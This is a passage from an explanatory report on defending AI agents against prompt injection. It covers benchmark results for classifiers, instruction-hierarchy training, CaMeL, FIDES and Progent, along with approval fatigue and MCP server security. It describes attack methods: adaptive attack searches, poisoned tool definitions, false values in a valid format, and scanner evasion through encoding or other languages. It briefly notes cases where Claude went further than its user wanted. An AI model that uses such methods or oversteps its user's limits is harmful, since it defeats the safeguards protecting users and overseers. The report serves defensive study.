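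Classifiers also miss attacks that look like normal business. According to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception con artists use on people. Outside researchers reported one such email to the company in 2025, and it worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. OpenAI argues that catching such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, and that the filter often lacks the needed context. For example, a filter given only a customer's email can't determine whether the shop promised her a free helmet.

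### Passing on only the fields the agent needs

Yu and colleagues' own method, published in January 2026, looks for the data the agent needs rather than for attacks. Suppose Dana's agent needs a customer's email address, and the database returns a full record with a page of comments.

1. Before the call, the model states what data it expects, what format the data should have and what limits apply. Here it expects one email address.
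2. After the call, the model reads the record with these requirements in view and extracts only the data that fits.
3. The agent receives the address and never sees the comments.

This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, such as the customer's complaint. In those cases, a second check tests whether a model shown the text tries to call a tool. If it does, the host either rejects the text or has the model remove the words that prompted the call. An honest refund request to a support agent might also prompt a call.

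The combination stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks, at a high cost in usefulness. These are the results without the defence and with it, for the strongest of the three attacks:

| Model | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% → 48.5% | 26.5% → 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% → 28.9% | 22.2% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% → 45.4% | 29.8% → 0.1% |

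Extraction alone reduced task completion less. Qwen3-32B still completed 63.9% of tasks, and on average 0.8% of attacks succeeded. Yu and colleagues found that models which reason more extract data better but make more mistakes in the second check, because they remove ordinary text that the task needs.

The main weakness is a false value in the correct format. If the record contains an attacker's email address where the customer's should be, the address passes every format check and the agent uses the tool it was supposed to use. This gap is serious because attacks on the inputs to a tool call were among the most successful in the benchmarks described earlier. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop such attacks, and they didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

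### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, the ranking of roles that places tool results below the user and the system prompt. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, define it precisely. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions of role *i* allow, starting with the highest role. Then

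Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only when it is compatible with everything above it. If the shop's system prompt forbids refunds above €200 and an email asks for €500, the model ignores the email. But if the email asks the agent to copy in another address, and neither the shop nor Dana has ruled that out, this rule, read literally, allows it because there is no conflict. The ranking also doesn't help against poisoned tool definitions, because the original proposal places tool definitions in the system message.

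Early versions of this training were weak. Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* (2024) reports tests by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which the hierarchy had little effect on common injection techniques. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

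Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against a second model that writes attacks:

1. They prepared simple tasks in which a high-ranking message sets a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. A short program checks whether a response obeys the rule, so no model has to judge it.
2. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule. It tries the message out, sees the result and revises it a limited number of times. The attacking model itself stays the same, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a GPT-5 Mini that keeps improving.
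3. GPT-5 Mini answers the final version several times, and training rewards the responses that pass the check.

Some tasks only look forbidden, and there a refusal counts as a failure. Without them, the model learned to refuse far too often.

Average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections, it rose from 44% to 100%. The model kept its scores on science and mathematics questions, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model's chat responses fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users like its style fell from 46% to 40%.

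OpenAI has since put much more effort into attacking its own models. Its attacking model GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, took as much computing power to train as some of the company's largest runs of that kind. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its earlier models are "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red. The company then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that this model failed one-sixth as often as its best model from four months before on the company's hardest test of *direct* injection, where the attack comes through the chat.

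TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, and more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. The model had trained against GPT-Red, so the 0.05% rate is weak evidence of how well it resists other attackers. In Gray Swan's July benchmark of indirect injection, human-written attacks succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts in 20% of cases.

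Anthropic similarly places injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. In its browser extension, an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 13.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5. Newer Claude models resist injections much better, but the stronger version of Shade still got past Opus 5 in most attempts.

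### What happens when the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks designed for each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and two target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences.

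One of the methods was an automated search. A language model proposed an attack, the researchers' software ran it against the defended agent and scored the outcome, and the model used the best attempts to write new ones, up to 800 times per scenario. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is the median number of tries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded.

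| Defence | Tasks completed when not under attack | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
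| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, an instruction in the outside text probably caused them.

The defences that left the agent as useful as before hardly protected it. PIGuard protected the agent best, but with it the agent could do only about half as many of its ordinary tasks. In a separate competition, more than 500 participants collectively broke every defended scenario they were given. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare it with the participants' attacks.

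The results depend partly on the model. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, but 47% with delimiters and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a longer search would raise these rates. The only marking method they tested was delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against, so datamarking and encoding might do better.

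Zhan, Fang and colleagues also got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). Adapting an attack to a defence may be getting easier. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three recent defences and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

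### Six reasons why defences fail

Ji and colleagues examined the logs of failed defences in their study and found six underlying causes:

- *Loose control over tools.* The system narrows the agent's tool list but leaves in a tool that serves the attacker.
- *Loose control over inputs.* It approves the right tool without checking details such as the recipient.
- *Incomplete isolation.* Outside text reaches a part of the system that should never see it.
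- *Wrong judgements.* A model that checks for attacks makes a mistake.
- *Gaps in the rules.* Nobody wrote a rule for the case that came up.
- *Poor generalisation.* Training on one kind of injected text doesn't carry over to another.

Wrong judgements were common in systems that used a language model as the checker. Meta's LlamaFirewall, for example, approved a call that created an account when the user had only asked for a comparison of investments. The checking model had generated a made-up reason why the account might be useful.

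Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, lowered the average attack success rate on an 8-billion-parameter model from 45.9% to 11.8%. Most of the other defences in the study, which ran on GPT-4o, left rates below 5%. Poor generalisation probably explains SecAlign's higher rate, since its training data consisted mainly of documents with injected text, which look quite different from tool results.

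An adaptive attack can still be a weak test of a defence if little effort goes into it. Ji and colleagues also wrote adaptive attacks, which doubled the success rate against some defences and nearly quintupled it against MELON. The highest rate was still only 5.4%, and the rate against MELON was 4.5%, far below what Nasr and colleagues achieved. The two teams used different models, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Ji and colleagues did little tuning and did not run a long search.

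Their study follows earlier work in treating tool definitions as trustworthy, and AgentDojo puts its attacks in tool results. A low attack success rate in these tests therefore provides little evidence about resistance to poisoned definitions.

### Do layers raise the attacker's cost?

Defenders reply that no single layer needs to be perfect, because an attacker has to get through all of them. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, which is the usual assumption in security research. Ji and colleagues argue that real attackers usually have limited resources and don't know which defences they face. An attacker who has to email the shop and wait for a reply that may never come is in a much worse position than a researcher who sees a classifier's score after every try.

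The best evidence for layered defenses comes from tests in which attackers could adapt. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to try to make a trained model break rules from its training tasks, with a bonus for each success. A second copy of the model acted as a monitor and checked each response.

| System | Tasks broken | Success per attempt | Average attempts per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
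| GPT-5 Mini after training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
| The same, with a monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

People tried harder against the trained model but succeeded less. The monitor also slowed an attacking model that was learning from its attempts. But these tasks involved keeping a secret or following a format, so they are indirect evidence about agents that use tools.

Anthropic's browser results are closer to real use. For Opus 4.5, an early set of safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%. An improved set, with better classifiers and a better response to detected attacks, reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either version, so it is unclear how much they disrupt legitimate use.

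The data from Nasr and colleagues also show that defences made attacks take more tries and succeed less often. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in every scenario, typically after 14 tries. Against Meta SecAlign, which is the same model with extra training, it succeeded in 96% of scenarios, typically after 37 tries. With PIGuard added, it succeeded in 64%, typically after 93 tries, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell from 73% to 38%. An attacker who can practise on their own copy of the agent can easily make 93 tries.

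Layered defences can also let through more attacks than their separate failure rates suggest. Two defences that each let through 10% of attacks would together let through 1% only if their failures were independent. Text that fools the agent may well fool a monitor built on the same model, and an attacker can tune it against both at once. Guo and colleagues' monitor stopped only about two-fifths of the attacks that still succeeded after training. They also found that some added safeguards helped the original GPT-5 Mini but made the trained version less capable and no more secure.

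Microsoft also tries to prevent harm from injections that it fails to block. It restricts which data its Copilot assistant can reach, blocks known ways of sending data out and asks users to approve some actions.

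## Can a system's design limit the reach of untrusted text?

Some defences are designed on the assumption that untrusted text will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what a fooled model can do. Ordinary software outside the model decides which actions to allow, using rules that a persuasive email can't change. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) traces such designs to the reference monitor, an old computer security idea in which a program checks every attempt to use a resource. The main drawback is that these rules also block some of the work people want done.

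### A planner that never reads the email

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an agent between two models. The planner takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. A piece of ordinary software, the controller, passes data between them. If Dana asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

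1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner writes a reply that contains `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary when it shows the reply to Dana.

An instruction in the email can spoil the summary, but it can't trigger a tool call. The planner may read the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can check it, for example when the answer must be one of a few fixed categories.

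Willison called his proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the planner undoes the protection. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into a request.

The pattern has another gap, which Willison learned of two years later. If Dana asks the agent to write to an address mentioned in an email, the quarantined model has to find the address, and hostile text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner then sends the message there without seeing the address.

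### CaMeL: a program, labels and a policy

Google DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered.

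1. *Program.* The planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. *Extraction.* A special interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from the notes, the quarantined model extracts it in a required format, such as an email address.
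3. *Labels.* The interpreter attaches labels, known as capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they record where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values come from which others, so it knows that the address came from the notes.
4. *Policy.* Before each tool call, a small function examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. For instance, it may allow an email only to a recipient the user trusts, and otherwise ask the user.

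An instruction in the notes can't add a step, because the planner finished the program before the system read the notes. The instruction can still replace Bob's address with the attacker's, but the policy should catch that. If it changes the document's name, Bob could receive the wrong file, unless that file's label excludes him as a reader.

The split also helps with privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so a small model on the user's own computer may be enough. In that case, the company that runs the planner never sees the notes.

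*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's published results with OpenAI's o3, now an old model. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded.

CaMeL's designers also found ways to leak data from it. For example, if a program visits a web page only when a customer's balance is negative, the page's owner can learn from a visit that the balance is negative, although the program never sent the number. An attacker can similarly leak data by causing an error at a point that depends on private data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's error handling and flexible data types make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

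Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and the designers list this work as a burden on users. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he finds such rules hard to get right.

### FIDES: hiding only the risky data

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual agent loop and labels all the data in it. In the design by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and may have a set of permitted readers. A combination of two pieces is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both may read the result:

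readers(A combined with B) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

If Dana and her supervisor may read a payment record, and Dana and the customer may read an email, only Dana may read a summary of both.

The planner's context has a label too. Once the planner reads an untrusted email, its context is labeled untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential calls from then on. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in variables, as the two-model pattern does, while leaving trusted data visible. The planner can read a variable if necessary, but the policy may then block certain calls.

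Sometimes the planner needs only one fact from the hidden text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the planner sees only that answer. The meeting's details stay in a variable that goes directly into the calendar tool. The answer is still untrusted, but a yes or no can hardly contain an instruction, so the policy can make an exception for it. (Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it.)

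With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none once the checks were on. The checks stopped every attack on the ordinary agent as well, but it then failed most of its tasks in three of the four areas. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

| Area | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
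| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding the data recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy allowed many tools anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% in travel. Newer models would probably do better, but they can't fix every failure, because some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

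The zero is less impressive than it looks because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every field the test attacked. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know where the attacks will come from.

### Progent: permissions for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the model read anything and restrict only its tool calls. A policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and the inputs it may take, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A second model writes the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

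1. The policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The second model proposes allowing the agent to read emails, look up the account and post on Slack. This adds permissions, so someone has to approve it.
3. The agent looks up the user's account name. The second model proposes allowing posts to that account only, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
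4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

Hostile text can lead the second model to propose a looser policy, but Progent detects the loosening with a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly. The solver compares the old policy P with the new policy P′, and Progent applies the change automatically only if P′ ⊆ P, meaning the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows.

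Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, the researchers had the software approve every new permission to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed a decision. That is a best case, because the test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

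Progent is also easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL or FIDES because it can sit between the agent and its MCP servers, though from there it can't control the agent's built-in tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

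### Attackers who know the design

Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that the evidence for all these systems comes only from tests with fixed attacks. Filters and training also looked strong in such tests, until Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence. The warning is a little overstated, because Shi and colleagues had already tried three kinds of attack designed for Progent, including text that urged the second model to loosen the rules. These raised the attack success rate only slightly. But nobody has yet run the same independent test on all these systems with attackers who know their designs.

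Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of their own on Progent. Their adapted attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, in the hope that the second model would allow it. The table shows average attack success rates over three runs:

| Area | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
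| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one overall, probably because its softer wording was also less effective on the agent. The result may therefore reflect the weakness of the attack as much as the strength of the defence. The test used one attack template, eight user tasks in each area and a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which also wrote the policies. It did not include an attack that used only tools the policy already allowed, which is the most obvious way to get around Progent.

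The drawbacks were much greater than in the original study. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. A small model probably writes worse policies than GPT-4o, which could explain much of the drop in completed tasks. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds defences of this type.

A software error can also defeat a sound design. Ji and colleagues aimed one of their attacks at gaps in the isolation between trusted and untrusted parts, and found a previously unknown vulnerability in one framework.

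### Simpler rules for developers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a developer can apply without building a new kind of agent. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, a person has to supervise the agent, or there has to be some other reliable check on it. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but is broader, because property C covers both sending data out and any change the agent makes, such as issuing a refund.

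The bicycle shop could drop any one of the three. Without A, the agent would read emails only from trusted senders, which is useless for customer support. Without B, it couldn't look up payments. The practical choice is to restrict C by having the agent write drafts for Dana to send. Meta stresses that an agent that follows the rule can still give the user false information, and that the protection fails if the user confirms actions without checking them.

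Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to build such agents:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
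| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Affect the choice, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
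| Two models | A planner handles variables whose contents it can't see | Put a false value in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The host removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, if it is in the data that comes back |

All six patterns prevent the agent from taking on arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. A shop could use several patterns, such as an action selector for its public chatbot and map-reduce for sorting invoices.

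### Do people read what they approve?

Most of these designs ask the user when the rules can't decide. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" to everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Neither percentage proves that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

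An experiment in the August post is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

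People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some may have just disliked the plan, but the gap suggests that a system should ask for approval rarely and show people something worth reading when it does.

Even when a person reviews an agent's actions carefully, their approval covers only the action they are shown. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person can stop the reply, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises companies to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send, and to give it short-lived credentials for the task.

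### Restricted modes in current products

Claude Code can run in a sandbox that isolates its tools. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. At the other extreme, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Auto mode, the default on most individual and team plans since August 2026, sits between the two. It lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely, while a second model, a classifier, reviews riskier actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. The design borrows from the two-model pattern, but because a model makes the decision, it can't guarantee that every harmful action is blocked.

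In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, it blocked 83%. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so the result shows little about what auto mode adds. The difference was clearer for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI has since updated that review. All the attacks were fixed in advance and had been tuned against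 an older Claude model.

### What these designs leave open

The hardest tasks to protect are those whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues define the easier kind precisely. Let D be all the data the agent might find, and S(d) the sets of actions that would complete the task if the data were d. The task is *data independent* if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

In other words, at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data are, so a planner can choose it in advance. This condition fails for 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but for about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks.

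Dana's request about the double charge is close to data independent. She said what the complaint was about, so a planner could decide to fetch the ticket, look up the customer's payments and draft a reply. If she had written only "deal with ticket 4182", the right steps would depend on the customer's email. A quarantined model could choose from a short list, such as refund, repair or pass to Dana, but the customer's words would influence the choice, and a dishonest customer could word the email to get a refund. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem in this field. The usual answer is to ask the user, which has all the weaknesses of approval.

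False data can do harm without containing any instruction. Shi and colleagues left two AgentDojo attacks out of their tests of Progent because these only steered the agent towards a different hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could change it, and that a person couldn't tell the difference either. That is a fair reason not to count the attacks as failures of Progent, but the user still books the wrong hotel. CaMeL's designers likewise exclude attacks that only distort text, so a quarantined model could give Dana a misleading summary that she might act on.

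Labels are only as reliable as whoever or whatever assigns them. The systems normally treat the user's message as trusted, even if it includes text pasted from a stranger's email. Narisetty and colleagues also note that the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

Tool definitions are a larger gap for anyone who connects outside servers. Costa and colleagues assume that these definitions are trustworthy, and Ji and colleagues attribute the same assumption to CaMeL and Progent. A poisoned description would therefore directly reach the planner, the part of the system that is supposed to be safe. Rules about recipients and amounts would still limit the damage, but none of these designs lets the shop check whether a server's definitions are trustworthy.

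## How are connections vetted before use and audited afterwards?

The designs in the last section assume that tool definitions are trustworthy, so someone has to check those definitions. Suppose the bicycle shop wants to connect its agent to a delivery company's MCP server so customers can track their parcels. The shop can vet the server beforehand, watch for changes while the agent uses it, and keep a log in case something goes wrong.

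### What a registry verifies

The official MCP Registry is a public list of servers. It holds each server's name, a description and directions for finding or installing it, but none of the code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, every name includes a GitHub account or a web domain, and publishers must prove they control it. A stranger therefore can't list a server under the delivery company's domain. Model Context Protocol (2025) described the rest of an entry as "self-reported information" when the registry opened.

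This check makes impersonation harder. Postmark was not involved in the postmark-mcp package that copied users' emails, so the package's developer could not have listed it under Postmark's domain. But the developer could have listed it under a personal GitHub account, and users would have had to notice the difference.

The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to package libraries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy its list. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security holes. The policy tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". When the maintainers remove a server, they normally only mark its entry as deleted, and each marketplace decides how to respond. A maintainer quoted by Socket said the project was putting off code scanning and measures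 against tool poisoning until after its first version. These rules date from the registry's preview phase and may change.

Even a stricter registry would miss some attacks. A registry can evaluate only what a developer submits, and a malicious server can behave well until users trust it (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026, *MCP-DPT*).

### Code, credentials and the NSA's guidance

The NSA paper of May 2026 argues that MCP spread faster than its security model developed, and that the specification leaves too much to the people who implement it. Most of its advice is ordinary security practice applied to MCP:

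- Choose servers that someone still maintains, and give their code the strictest review the organisation has.
- Run servers locally where possible, especially for private data, and list the approved ones in an internal registry.
- Keep tools for public data, such as weather reports, apart from tools for sensitive data, such as health records.
- Run each tool in a sandbox without access to files and networks it doesn't need.
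- Send outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only listed addresses.
- Check the inputs of every call, and treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool has passed a review.
- Sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter them or send them again later.
- Keep an inventory of servers and their versions, install security fixes, and regularly scan the organisation's own network for servers that nobody approved.

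Code review works best for a server that the shop installs itself. The delivery company's server runs on that company's machines, so the shop can't read its code or tell when it changes. A review also covers only one version. The first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp would have passed review, and a user who stayed on one of them would have avoided the harmful update.

For one package format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires the registry entry to include a hash, a short string computed from the package file. The registry doesn't check the hash, but MCP clients do before they install the package. A match shows that the user has the file the publisher listed, but that file could still be malicious.

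The shop can limit the damage from a bad server by restricting the credentials it gives that server. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program gets only the access its job requires. The delivery server needs parcel numbers but no payment records, and the database server needs to read payments but not change them. If the database itself enforces the read-only limit, the agent can't get around it, however convincing an attacker's text is. The NSA analysts found that GitHub's MCP server could give tools access to all of a user's repositories, public and private, which made the GitHub demonstration possible.

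The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides little help with this. At the time of the guidance, it had no standard way for a client and server to exchange permissions based on a person's role, and it didn't require access tokens to expire. The July 2026 revision tightened some login rules, including by forbidding clients to reuse credentials from one login service with another.

### What a scanner catches

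A definition scanner checks tool descriptions before they reach the model and flags suspicious ones. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple one to test the checks they recommend. It looked for wording typical of an instruction (such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address), encoded text, and unusual length. They ran it on the tool descriptions from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

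| Check | Attack scenarios caught | Harmless descriptions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-like wording | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The first check caught all the detected scenarios. Some of the other 25 got through because their harmful text was in a tool result rather than the description. In others, the instruction was phrased as a policy, written in another language, built around a file path or hidden in invisible characters. The encoding check looked for two common formats, but the encoded attacks used ROT13, which shifts each letter by 13 places in the alphabet.

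The 44.4% doesn't measure how much harm the scanner would prevent, because some of the missed attacks are much more dangerous than others. In the main experiment, invisible characters never worked, while instructions in Chinese or German usually did. An attacker who knows the scanner's rules could also reword a description that it would otherwise catch.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that had good reason to mention a related tool, for example to recommend it for a certain kind of file. At the same false-alarm rate, the scanner would flag about two of the bicycle shop's 30 definitions. That is manageable, because someone has to read each flagged definition only once, and again when it changes. Scanning every tool result produces far more alarms.

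Commercial scanners often add a language model to such rules. Rostamzadeh and colleagues assessed 13 defences for MCP, including several scanners, against 49 kinds of attack. They judged 11 of the 13 suitable for tool poisoning, but only one for an attacker who intercepts messages between client and server. They assessed the design of each defence and didn't measure how many attacks it stops.

### How secure are public servers?

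Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest survey that contacted running servers, reported in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They found 28,715 possible servers through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices. They sent each one an MCP handshake and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

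| How the server identifies its callers | Servers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth, a standard that lets users log in and grant access | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Some servers, such as a public weather service, may not need a login. Most of the servers without one that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected to it could read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

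The same team also tested 119 servers that use OAuth for login and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Nearly all (96.6%) had flaws in the way new client programs register themselves, a method that the July 2026 revision has since deprecated. The team excluded servers it couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so better-protected servers may have fewer flaws.

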